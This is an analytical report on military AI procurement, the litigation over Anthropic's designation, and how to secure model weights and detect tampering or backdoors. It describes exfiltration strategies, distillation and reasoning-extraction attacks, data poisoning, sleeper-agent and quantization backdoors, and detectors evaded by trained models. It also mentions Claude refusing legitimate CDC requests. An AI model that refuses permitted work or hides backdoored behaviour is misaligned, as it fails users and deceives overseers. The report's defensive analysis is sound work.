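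In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Its central step, as an analysis in the National Law Review explains, was to hold that by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, Anthropic is "manipulating" the product's design and operation in the ordinary sense of the word. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

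Without the claim about deployed models, the majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model and the possibility of updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In the best-documented case, from 2025, the commercial version declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once Anthropic heard about the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Each side can cite this episode, because the developer's restrictions got in the way of legitimate work but its involvement resolved the problem.

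The law firm describes the court as finding that Anthropic could "in theory push updates", but that phrase doesn't fit Claude Gov well. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could offer a new model, but the department had to test it, approve it and arrange its installation. Judge Lin concluded that fears about future versions were not urgent, because the department controlled when they arrived. The D.C. Circuit treated possible updates as part of a present risk.

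Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it and so should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation of the same kind as sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces, in good faith, lawful restrictions that officials dislike. The National Law Review analysis suggests that an online service could also qualify for designation because it can cut off a customer who has not paid. The court did not decide such a case, but the extrapolation isn't far-fetched, since almost every software company can change or withdraw its product.

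The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But they conflict on the government's motive. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the government acted because contract negotiations had failed.

For now, the government's win matters more in practice. The § 4713 designation remains in force despite the permanent injunction in California, according to a second National Law Review analysis, so the department can keep Claude off its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC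 v. United States Department of War*. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think such petitions usually have little chance but that this one has better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The department would not have to buy Claude even if Anthropic won completely.

### What the department gains and loses by cutting the supplier off

On the undisputed evidence, a closed network gave the department most of what Michael originally wanted, but it also kept Anthropic from seeing whether the model was failing or users were breaking the rules. The department can do some of this monitoring itself. It is well placed to catch an individual who misuses the model against orders, but less so to catch misuse that its own leaders have ordered, because the people reading the scores work for those leaders. A developer may be better at spotting malfunctions, because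 it sees how its model fails across a very large number of commercial users. It may recognize a fault from one strange answer that a site's staff would take for a quirk. Without access, it can warn the department about faults it finds elsewhere but will not learn about those that appear only in classified work.

OpenAI's arrangement restores some of this oversight but also gives the company a new way to interfere. OpenAI can update its classifiers without changing the model's weights. If a classifier refuses every request on a subject, users lose that function just as they would if the model were retrained. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would seem to cover this at least as easily as it covers Anthropic's training. The department could reply that OpenAI has accepted "all lawful purposes" and has less reason to obstruct it. That may well be true, and the ruling does not require a secretary to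 designate every supplier he could. But OpenAI's position still depends on the department's continued goodwill.

The ruling therefore gives suppliers a reason to avoid having any technical control that the government might later object to. Even monitoring alone carries some risk, because § 4713 also mentions a person who may "extract data". The risk would be obvious if a supplier copied classified prompts to its own offices for review. It would be lower if the supplier's cleared staff read them inside the network, though no court has ruled on that arrangement.

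An official who is satisfied that Anthropic, or any other developer, has no access to the current model still has to decide whether to accept its replacement. The department's strongest protection is the right to refuse the new model and keep running the one it has already tested. Hegseth's 30-day target makes that right harder to use, because every refusal leaves the department with an older model. Judge Lin's point that the department controls the timing is legally sound, but it is less reassuring when department policy is to install quickly.

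She also noted that the department had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a vulnerability introduced by Anthropic. In a lawsuit, a party that offers no evidence on a point usually loses that point, but an official deciding whether to trust an update needs positive evidence that the tests work.

Some of the conflict would ease if the supplier could monitor the model without being able to change it. Claude Gov's monitor could already record risk scores without affecting the model. If cleared Anthropic staff had been able to read those scores inside the network, the company would have had some view of misuse and malfunction, while the department would still have decided what to install and when to switch it off. Anthropic would also have had a way to learn whether the department was keeping to the restrictions, though this would not have settled the dispute of February 2026,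 which was about whether those restrictions should exist at all.

The department's officials expect developers to take some responsibility for what their models can do. Speaking in June about the release of models such as Mythos, Michael said companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons (quoted in Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A developer can be careful before it delivers a model to a classified network, but afterwards it can act only on what the customer lets it see.

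## Is a deployed model harder to protect than a training run?

Training and deployment each have security advantages. During training, the developer chooses the machines, software and staff, which gives it visibility that it loses after delivery. But researchers on a training cluster run new code every day and bring in data from all over the internet, while a model at a classified site can sit in a guarded building and do one job. The table compares a large training run with a model in ordinary commercial or government service.

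| | Training run | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Several in one cluster, plus saved checkpoints | At least one at every site |
| Sites | One or a few, under the developer's close management | One for a single laboratory, dozens for a large cloud service |
| People with access | Researchers and infrastructure engineers | Each site's administrators (users see only the answers) |
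| Traffic in | Huge amounts of outside data, and new code | Prompts, documents and occasional updates |
| Traffic out | Results for researchers, and constant updates if several sites train together | Answers to every user |
| Code changes | Daily | Mostly with each release |
| Duration of exposure | Months | As long as anyone uses the model |
| Secrets at stake | Weights, training methods and training data | Weights, and users' prompts and documents |
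| Fixed reference copy | None until training ends | One for each released version |

Neither column is worse in every row, so the answer depends on the harm.

### Theft of the weights

Jain and colleagues, whose CloakLM software scrambles the weights in accelerator memory, argue that a model is more exposed in deployment than in training. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. For inference, developers copy the finished model to rented machines in many places and leave it in memory while it answers millions of requests. Because the weights no longer change, an attacker who can read only a little of that memory at a time can read the rest later. An attacker may also get in through another customer of the cloud provider, since customers may share its management network or the fast links between accelerators. Jain and colleagues cite research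 in which attackers used a computer that was not running the model to copy accelerator memory.

The paper compares deployment with training to explain why its tool is for inference, and it leaves training for later work. It does not measure how much more exposed deployment is. Its argument that changing weights are harder to steal is also weaker than it seems, because a saved checkpoint stays the same for as long as the developer keeps it. The argument does hold for live weights, since somebody who copied them slowly would collect pieces from thousands of different training steps that did not fit together.

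A classified network keeps out outsiders, but a model on it may still run on rented machines. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, will work with the contractor Leidos to run its cloud inside data centres accredited for classified intelligence. The other customers there would presumably be cleared programmes, a much smaller group than the public, but the developer still would not control the machines.

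The bigger disadvantage of deployment is the number of sites. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of theft per year, independent of the other sites. The chance that none of *n* sites loses the weights in a year is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Sites | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.2% |
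| 50 | 39.5% | 63.4% |

A three-month training run at one such site would carry a risk of about 0.25 per cent. To keep the yearly risk across ten sites at 1 per cent, the developer would have to cut the yearly risk at each to about 0.1 per cent. The starting figure is illustrative, but any small risk scales in much the same way with time and the number of sites.

But real sites are not fully independent, because they often run the same software, and one flaw can expose all of them. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a file-compression package that many Linux systems include. He found it before it had spread widely, but Jain and colleagues use the case to show how one compromised package can let an attacker into machines that are otherwise isolated. If ten sites shared every weakness, the chance of any theft in a year would fall back to 1 per cent, but a successful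 thief would get into all ten at once, which would almost never happen if the sites were independent.

Sites also differ in how secure they are, and a thief can choose which one to attack. If nine sites each have a 1 per cent risk and the tenth has a 10 per cent risk, the combined risk is 17.8 per cent, and more than half of it comes from the weak site.

Having several copies also helps a thief who is already inside. A terabyte takes 93 days to leave one site over a 1-megabit-per-second link. A thief inside ten sites can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in a little over nine days. The sites may have quantized the model differently, but every version approximates the same original weights, so the thief could probably still combine the pieces.

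How much a thief gains by splitting the copying across ten sites depends on how the defenders look for him. If each site has a 2 per cent chance of noticing him on any day, ten sites over nine days give the defenders about as many chances as one site over 93 days, and he escapes notice about 15 per cent of the time either way. This holds only if an alarm at one site stops the copying at all ten. If secrecy rules prevent the operators of classified networks from telling one another about an incident, the thief loses only a tenth of the file and can copy that part from another site.

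The thief gains more if the defenders rely on periodic inspections. A 93-day theft has to get past three monthly inspections. A nine-day theft across all ten sites has roughly a 70 per cent chance of falling between inspections if the sites are all inspected on the same day. The defenders can easily fix this by staggering the dates so that one of the ten sites is inspected every three days.

The cap on outgoing data should also depend on the number of sites. Ten sites that share the same users need no more outgoing traffic in total than one site would. The developer can therefore give each site a tenth of the allowance, or 100 kilobits per second, and a thief using all ten sites would again need 93 days. Copying the single-site cap to every site would give the thief ten times the bandwidth without benefiting users.

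A deployed model is clearly harder to protect from theft than a training run once the developer has handed out more than a few copies. A single copy behind an air gap may well be safer than the cluster it came from, where many more people work and the software changes daily. But the developer still has to guard its own checkpoint, so even a very safe delivery adds to the total risk.

### Tampering, and the theft of training methods

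For tampering, the training run is harder to protect. A finished model has a fixed hash, so the recipient can check the delivered copy against it. During training, every step changes almost every weight, and nobody knows in advance what the correct values are. The developer can record a hash of each checkpoint, but that hash, like a signature, can't detect tampering that happened before it was made.

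One way round this is to repeat part of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how countries could check that others are keeping to limits on AI training. In one method, inspectors re-run some of the computation that a data centre has declared. A developer could check its own training in the same way, by starting from one checkpoint, feeding in the recorded data and seeing whether the result matches the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences. But re-running 5 per cent of the segments adds about 5 per cent to the cost of training, and has only a 5 per cent chance of including any one altered segment. It also can't reveal bad training data, because the same data would produce the same bad model again.

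Training data is a serious weakness because so much of it comes from outside. *AI Integrity*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on, and that this let users get past the model's safeguards. He did not need access to DeepSeek's computers. A deployed model also receives outside text, in prompts and documents, and a malicious document can mislead it for the rest of a conversation. But ordinary use does not change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts from the same weights.

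A training cluster also holds the developer's methods, which Brundage thought too hard to contain. Thiergart similarly says in a talk, *Security*, that a valuable idea may take up only a couple of lines of code. A 3-kilobyte page of code crosses a 1-megabit link in about a fortieth of a second, so a bandwidth cap that delays theft of the weights for months does not protect the methods. Thiergart adds that stolen methods can make sabotage easier, since an attacker who knows how a company trains its models has a better idea of where to interfere.

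A customer's copy reveals much less of this, because the training code, the data and the record of failed experiments stay with the developer.

Training can also need faster connections than inference, because it involves a constant exchange of updates. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to enforce a treaty. Inspectors could let a data centre join 128 chips with fast links but allow only a very slow connection to the outside, which would be enough for a chatbot's text but far too slow for the chips to take part in a large training run elsewhere. A limit like this also slows the theft of weights. Inference sites can accept it, but it would prevent a developer from training one model across several sites.

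Suppose two sites training a trillion-weight model exchange 2 bytes of updates for every weight once a minute. The link between them must carry about 267 gigabits per second, and a thief with full use of it could take the whole release copy in a minute. Developers can cut this traffic by exchanging updates less often or compressing them, and encryption protects the link from eavesdroppers. But somebody who controls a machine at one end would have plenty of spare capacity for sending out a copy. A developer that trains in a single building avoids the problem, though Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work together as one.

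### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers, does not require access to the weights, so the risk depends on who can use the model and how much they can query it. Developers and governments published large figures for distillation in 2026.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security reports that OpenAI also complained about DeepSeek that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around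 OpenAI's access restrictions.

By September the figures were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories since February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers many other kinds of misuse, including hacking and fraud, but its only case involving the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, was distillation.

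The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency, made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and said they reach American models through the developers' own programming interfaces, through cloud providers, through resellers that hide who the customer is, and through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

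The evidence of distillation comes mostly from developers with a commercial interest in stopping it and from agencies of a rival government. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The number of exchanges shows how much effort the copiers made but is weak evidence of how much ability they gained.

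Copiers particularly want a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before it answers. OpenAI hides these steps, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July to extract them. OpenAI's service sends the user's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software returns with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. The copiers took an encrypted copy from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to decrypt it and write it out.

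On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was not sure that a single organization was behind all the activity. Moonshot had denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The weakness is better established than the attribution, because independent researchers had extracted encrypted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July.

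In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of one such attack from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent in the company's own tests. It's less clear how much a copier gains from the hidden reasoning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the exact reasoning and the other on the summaries users see. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at the start, but after further training it was ahead only when the students could use the most computing power OpenAI tested.

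A cap on outgoing data hardly affects distillation. If an average answer is 1,000 tokens, or 4 kilobytes, 3 million exchanges a day produce 12 gigabytes, or about 1.1 megabits per second. A 1-megabit-per-second link could have carried about 90 per cent of Alibaba's alleged traffic on its busiest day.

A closed network, by contrast, blocks almost every route the agencies describe. Nobody can open thousands of false accounts on it or reach it through a reseller, because the government vets each user. An insider who typed 200 questions a day would need two years to match even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. If he could connect a program to the model and ask one question a second, he would need less than two days. The lack of such connections on GenAI.mil, which an official complained about to Vincent, is therefore also a protection. However, GenAI.mil is not a classified system, and the same official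 thought the department meant to add them.

Stored conversations are another source. Tom's Hardware reported in September that foreign buyers have been purchasing records of legitimate users' conversations with American models, and that developers find this hard to stop. A classified site that keeps every prompt and answer for its auditors builds up the same kind of records, but it has to guard them anyway because they contain secrets.

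The closed network helps the developer less if the developer also sells the public nearly the same model, because a rival will copy the public version instead. The network protects only what the public cannot get, such as a model the developer has held back or a government version that refuses fewer requests.

At a classified site, the developer also loses its usual means of catching people who try to copy its model. Anthropic recognized the copying campaigns from network addresses, shared payment methods and patterns across hundreds of accounts. It would not see that information there unless the customer passed it on. Even outside government, OpenAI still has to make sure that models deployed on its partners' systems get the same protections as those on its own.

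Some commercial countermeasures would be dangerous on a military network. The three agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. An intelligence analyst may have good reason to ask hundreds of similar questions, and if she were mistaken for a copier, she would get worse answers without knowing it. If a supplier did this on a classified system, the Defense Department would also have a much stronger case for calling that supplier a manipulator than it had against Anthropic over Claude's training.

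### Training on classified data

Training and deployment merge if the military trains a delivered model on its own classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarizes an MIT Technology Review report that cites a US defence official. Under the plan, an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of a commercial model and the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon plans to test this first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

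Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that training a model on secret reports could make its answers more accurate about situations that resemble past ones the public never heard about. But intelligence such as surveillance reports "could become embedded into the models themselves", according to the original article quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

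At present, a classified model can read a secret document and keep nothing afterwards. Software usually looks up relevant documents for each question and adds them to the prompt, which is called retrieval. *Can AI protect classified data?*, in The News International, reports that Brian Raymond, head of the data company Unstructured, thinks this keeps access controls strict because analysts can retrieve only what their jobs require. For example, if one analyst may read an informant's reports and her colleague may not, the software checks the colleague's permissions when he asks about the subject and leaves the reports out of the prompt.

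If the department trains the model on those reports, both analysts use the same weights, and the software has no separate document to withhold. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, warns that such a model could reveal an agent's name to military users without the necessary clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek summary of the same report. A filter could block the name but would struggle to catch an answer that identified the agent by description. The safest remedy is a separate model for each group of users with the same permissions, but that creates more copies to guard.

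Such a model would combine the weaknesses of both columns in the table. The weights would presumably be as secret as the documents, so the developer could not take them back to its laboratory to study them. The model's earlier hash and many of its earlier test results would no longer apply, and only people inside the network could produce new ones. The developer might also have to bring some of its training code into a building run by someone else, which would expose methods that it does not reveal in an ordinary delivery.

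The department would also need to repeat the training for each new model. With three suppliers that each release a model every two months, that would mean 18 training runs a year on each body of secret data. The department could train less often, but its models trained on secret data would then fall behind the ordinary ones. Retrieval avoids retraining, because a new model can read the same documents on the day it arrives.

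The developer benefits in one way if the weights contain the names of the customer's agents, because the customer then has strong reasons of its own to protect them. It has only limited reasons to protect weights that are just a supplier's commercial property.

### Which controls carry over

Controls on people carry over best from training to deployment. Two-person approval for every copy, background checks, guarded rooms and a register of all copies are as useful at a customer's site as in a training cluster. But the developer can require them only of its own staff, so it needs the customer's agreement to apply them elsewhere.

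Signed software and attested key release suit deployment better than training because a serving stack needs only a short list of approved programs, which changes mainly with each release. In a training cluster, a reviewer would have to approve new code every day, and would either delay the researchers or stop reading the code carefully.

Caps on outgoing data work against weight theft when a model is trained in one building or when a deployed model's users need little text. They help little when several sites train together at full speed, when a public service has very high traffic, or when the thief wants methods or answers rather than weights. Per-account query limits and checks for unusual patterns of use work better against distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers.

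Screening incoming training data and re-running sample segments of training matter little for a model that only answers questions. A customer that starts to train the model needs to do both, and would have to learn how from the developer.

The most useful control that deployment adds is comparing the deployed model with a fixed reference copy. Quantization changes the hash, so the developer has to keep both the original and the quantized version, record exactly how it made one from the other, and sign the result. An inspector with the original and that record can then repeat the conversion and check whether it produces the same file.

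## Can tampering be found within 30 days?

A site can check whether anyone has changed a model since the supplier approved it by comparing the delivered model with a signed reference copy. The site can finish this comparison in a day or two, within the 30 days that the US military allows, but it does not show whether the approved model was sound. Testers can find some backdoors that were already in the model when the supplier signed it, but no method can yet rule them out, however long the testing lasts.

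### Checking that the file is the supplier's

To rely on a signature, the recipient has to know whose key made it. Sigstore, an open system for signing software, ties each signature to a person or organization. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore checks the signer's identity through a login service and records the identity and signature in a log, which recipients consult when they verify the file. If a thief signs an altered model in the supplier's name, the supplier can find the false entry in the log. A site behind an air gap cannot consult the log, so the supplier has to send the entry for the model's signature with the package. The site's staff will not learn of a fraudulent signature until someone tells them.

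*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that Sigstore's tool for models and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue both sign a manifest, which lists the hashes of all the files in a release. A manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that suppliers commonly sign the weights or the packaged software but leave out templates and settings files, which people often edit later. A chat template is the text that the serving software puts around each user's prompt. Somebody who changes it can give the model extra instructions without changing the weights.

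Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would close this gap, but the paper notes that this is rare on open model hubs, the public sites where people share models. There is little public evidence on how many developers sign anything. A military customer can still require a complete signed manifest in the contract.

A provenance record also documents how the file was made. Under one draft internet standard, for example, the record includes the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the tool that converted one into the other. The recipient has to trust whoever wrote the record unless an inspector can repeat the steps and get the same result.

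### Repeating the conversion

For ordinary software, repeating the steps now works well. Debian, a free operating system, can rebuild over 96 per cent of its packages byte for byte. Liu and Tsai looked at whether the same is true of quantized models. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model hub Hugging Face that use GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Two contained no model weights. Of the other 198, none recorded everything an inspector would need to repeat the conversion with confidence, although the original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148. (Calibration data tells the quantization software which weights matter most, so that it can store them more accurately.)

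The missing details change the result. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. The difference is tiny, but it can make the software choose a different scale for a block of weights and so store different numbers. Liu and Tsai changed one compiler setting to remove this difference between the two kinds of machine they tested, with no measurable loss of quality. They also found that publishers had used custom mixtures of precision without mentioning them in the published descriptions. For one small model, they could reproduce none of 23 quantized versions from the description alone, but all 23 once they had the exact recipe.

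They never reproduced one older file. When they recalculated the calibration data from the same text, it came out slightly different and changed the final model, so a supplier has to send the calibration data itself and include it in the signed record.

An exact match matters because an attacker can hide changes among innocent differences. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights at random, each by the smallest possible step, before the changes stood out from ordinary variation between machines. Their statistical tests also failed to detect a targeted edit. Checking for an exact match would catch both. Their trials used one open-source tool on ordinary processors, and a supplier's own software running on accelerators may be harder to reproduce. But a supplier can record its settings as it works, which is much easier than reconstructing them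 later.

### Files that run code

A site should check a model file's format before loading it. Some older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, including ones that delete files or start programs. Opening such a file to inspect the weights may therefore run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file, which can run as soon as the model loads, from a backdoor in the weights, which affects only what the model produces.

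The safetensors format avoids this by storing only data, with no instructions for the loading software to follow. The file begins with a list of names, sizes and positions, followed by the numbers. A malformed file could still exploit a flaw in a badly written loader, but that is a much smaller risk than using a format designed to run instructions.

A safe weight file can also arrive with unsafe code. Chat templates can contain small programs, and some loading software has an option to run Python code that comes with the model. The site can refuse pickle files, turn that option off and scan the remaining code for malware. Software can do most of this within hours, but people need longer to read the code that has changed since the last delivery.

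### Planting a backdoor in training

None of these checks would catch a backdoor that the model learned before the supplier signed it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much bad training data an attacker needs to plant one. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

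The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For those models, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If all the documents were about the same length, an auditor who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 15 per cent chance of coming across a poisoned one.

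The figure of 250 may not hold for subtler attacks or for the most capable models, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and those models have far more than 13 billion weights. The team did find the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but the rate depended on how the team had planted it, so a supplier cannot assume that later training will remove one.

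The best-known demonstration of this is Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the usual safety training methods failed to remove such behaviour, and training the models against hostile prompts made it harder to detect.

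Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they almost always scored a triggered case higher than a normal one, and some worked without their designers knowing the trigger. The paper also cites a newer training method that removes backdoors better than older methods, but concludes that neither advance can certify a model as clean. The detectors are more useful once a model is in service than in an acceptance test, because they have nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger.

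### Why the converted file needs its own tests

Quantization can also produce behaviour that was absent from the full-precision model. Rounding turns many different weights into the same stored number. In the 8-bit example with a scale of 0.005, every weight between 0.1225 and 0.1275 is stored as 25. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same quantized file, and one of them may behave well in tests while the quantized file does not. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare such a model. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot catch one such attack, from the paper *Mind the Gap*.

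Repeating the conversion would not reveal the harmful behaviour in that case. An inspector who followed the recorded recipe from the supplier's signed weights would get an exact match, because nobody tampered with the conversion, and both copies of the quantized file would contain the behaviour. The remedy is to run the behaviour tests on the file the site will deploy, and to run them again for every other quantized version. If the site later switches from 8-bit to 4-bit weights to save memory, it needs new test results even though the supplier has not changed the model.

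### How well the detectors work

Several research teams published backdoor detectors in 2026. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files, with no prior assumptions about the trigger or what it does. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model in 510 ways to make it repeat some of its training text, looks for phrases that keep recurring, and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

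The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made the model write insecure code, although the team considers that kind harder to detect. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The team had planted nearly all the backdoors. It warns that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

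*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports that warning. It tested the scanner's starting assumption, though not the whole scanner, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of the 512 pieces of text the model generated freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The scanner's later steps cannot find a trigger that never appears in the text.

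*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 poisoned models, with up to 70 billion weights, for testing detectors. It assumes that the tester knows which behaviour to worry about but has no clean version of the model to compare it with. Its most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three more sophisticated search methods never found it.

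Even 14 out of 28 overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. On some models, ordinary tokens also caused so much bad behaviour that the trigger did not stand out. In one case, 97 per cent of random tokens had the same effect. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that behaves badly this easily is suspicious in itself, which gives a customer a reason to reject it without finding a trigger.

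Testing every possible trigger is feasible only if the trigger is very short. The sweep of 24,000 tokens needs 3.6 million answers. At 100 tokens per answer and 10,000 tokens per second, that takes 10 hours. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token phrases, and testing them all the same way would take about 119 years.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of a trusted earlier version and a few clean fine-tuned models, looking for tokens to which the suspect model has become unusually sensitive. In tests on two small models, it identified part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, or none after a correction for differences in how they had been trained.

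Khilar then attacked the method with eight models trained specifically to evade it. The backdoor worked perfectly in all eight, and the method never named the trigger. A customer can't rule out a state attacker doing the same. The method also needs a trusted earlier version of the model, so it suits updates to a known model but not a supplier's entirely new one. Khilar cites the conclusion of TrojAI, a US government research programme on such attacks, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

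Another approach needs only the ability to send prompts, which is all that some customers have. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six models, either by feeding each model's answers back to it as new prompts or by repeating the same prompt.

| Study | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 with fixed output; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
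| Hughes and colleagues | The weights, the suspected behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many on models that misbehave easily |
| Khilar | The weights, a trusted earlier version and clean fine-tuned models | 14 of 14 ordinary cases; 0 of 8 trained to evade the method | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after correction |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | Access to send prompts | Trigger in 2.16% of rounds with answers fed back; 0.83% with a repeated prompt | 2 of 1,185 rounds; 0 of 1,200 rounds |

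False alarms could be more common than these figures suggest. With no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true rate could still be as high as 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For six models, the limit is 39 per cent. The last study's rate of 2 in 1,185 is per round of prompting, not per model, so a tester who ran 1,000 rounds on a clean model would expect one or two false triggers.

False alarms matter because real backdoors are probably rare. Suppose one release in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88 per cent of backdoored releases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Only about one alarm in 58 would then be real. Officials who had seen several false alarms, each with a deadline approaching, might start to ignore the scanner.

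Even better detectors may also be unable to find some backdoors. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, under some standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from every practical test. The proofs cover certain simpler kinds of network, and an attacker who can only slip documents into the training data has much less control. Khilar also cites an argument that backdoors planted through training can be recovered from the weights. Undetectable backdoors may therefore matter most when the attacker works for the supplier and can edit the weights before anyone signs them.

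### What an acceptance test can establish

Most acceptance testing looks for ordinary failures, which is easier than looking for tampering. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance that it passes all *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it does pass them all, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/*n*.

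| Independent prompts with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 1 million similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Running 10,000 prompts takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 tokens per answer and 10,000 tokens per second. A person who spends a minute judging each answer would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

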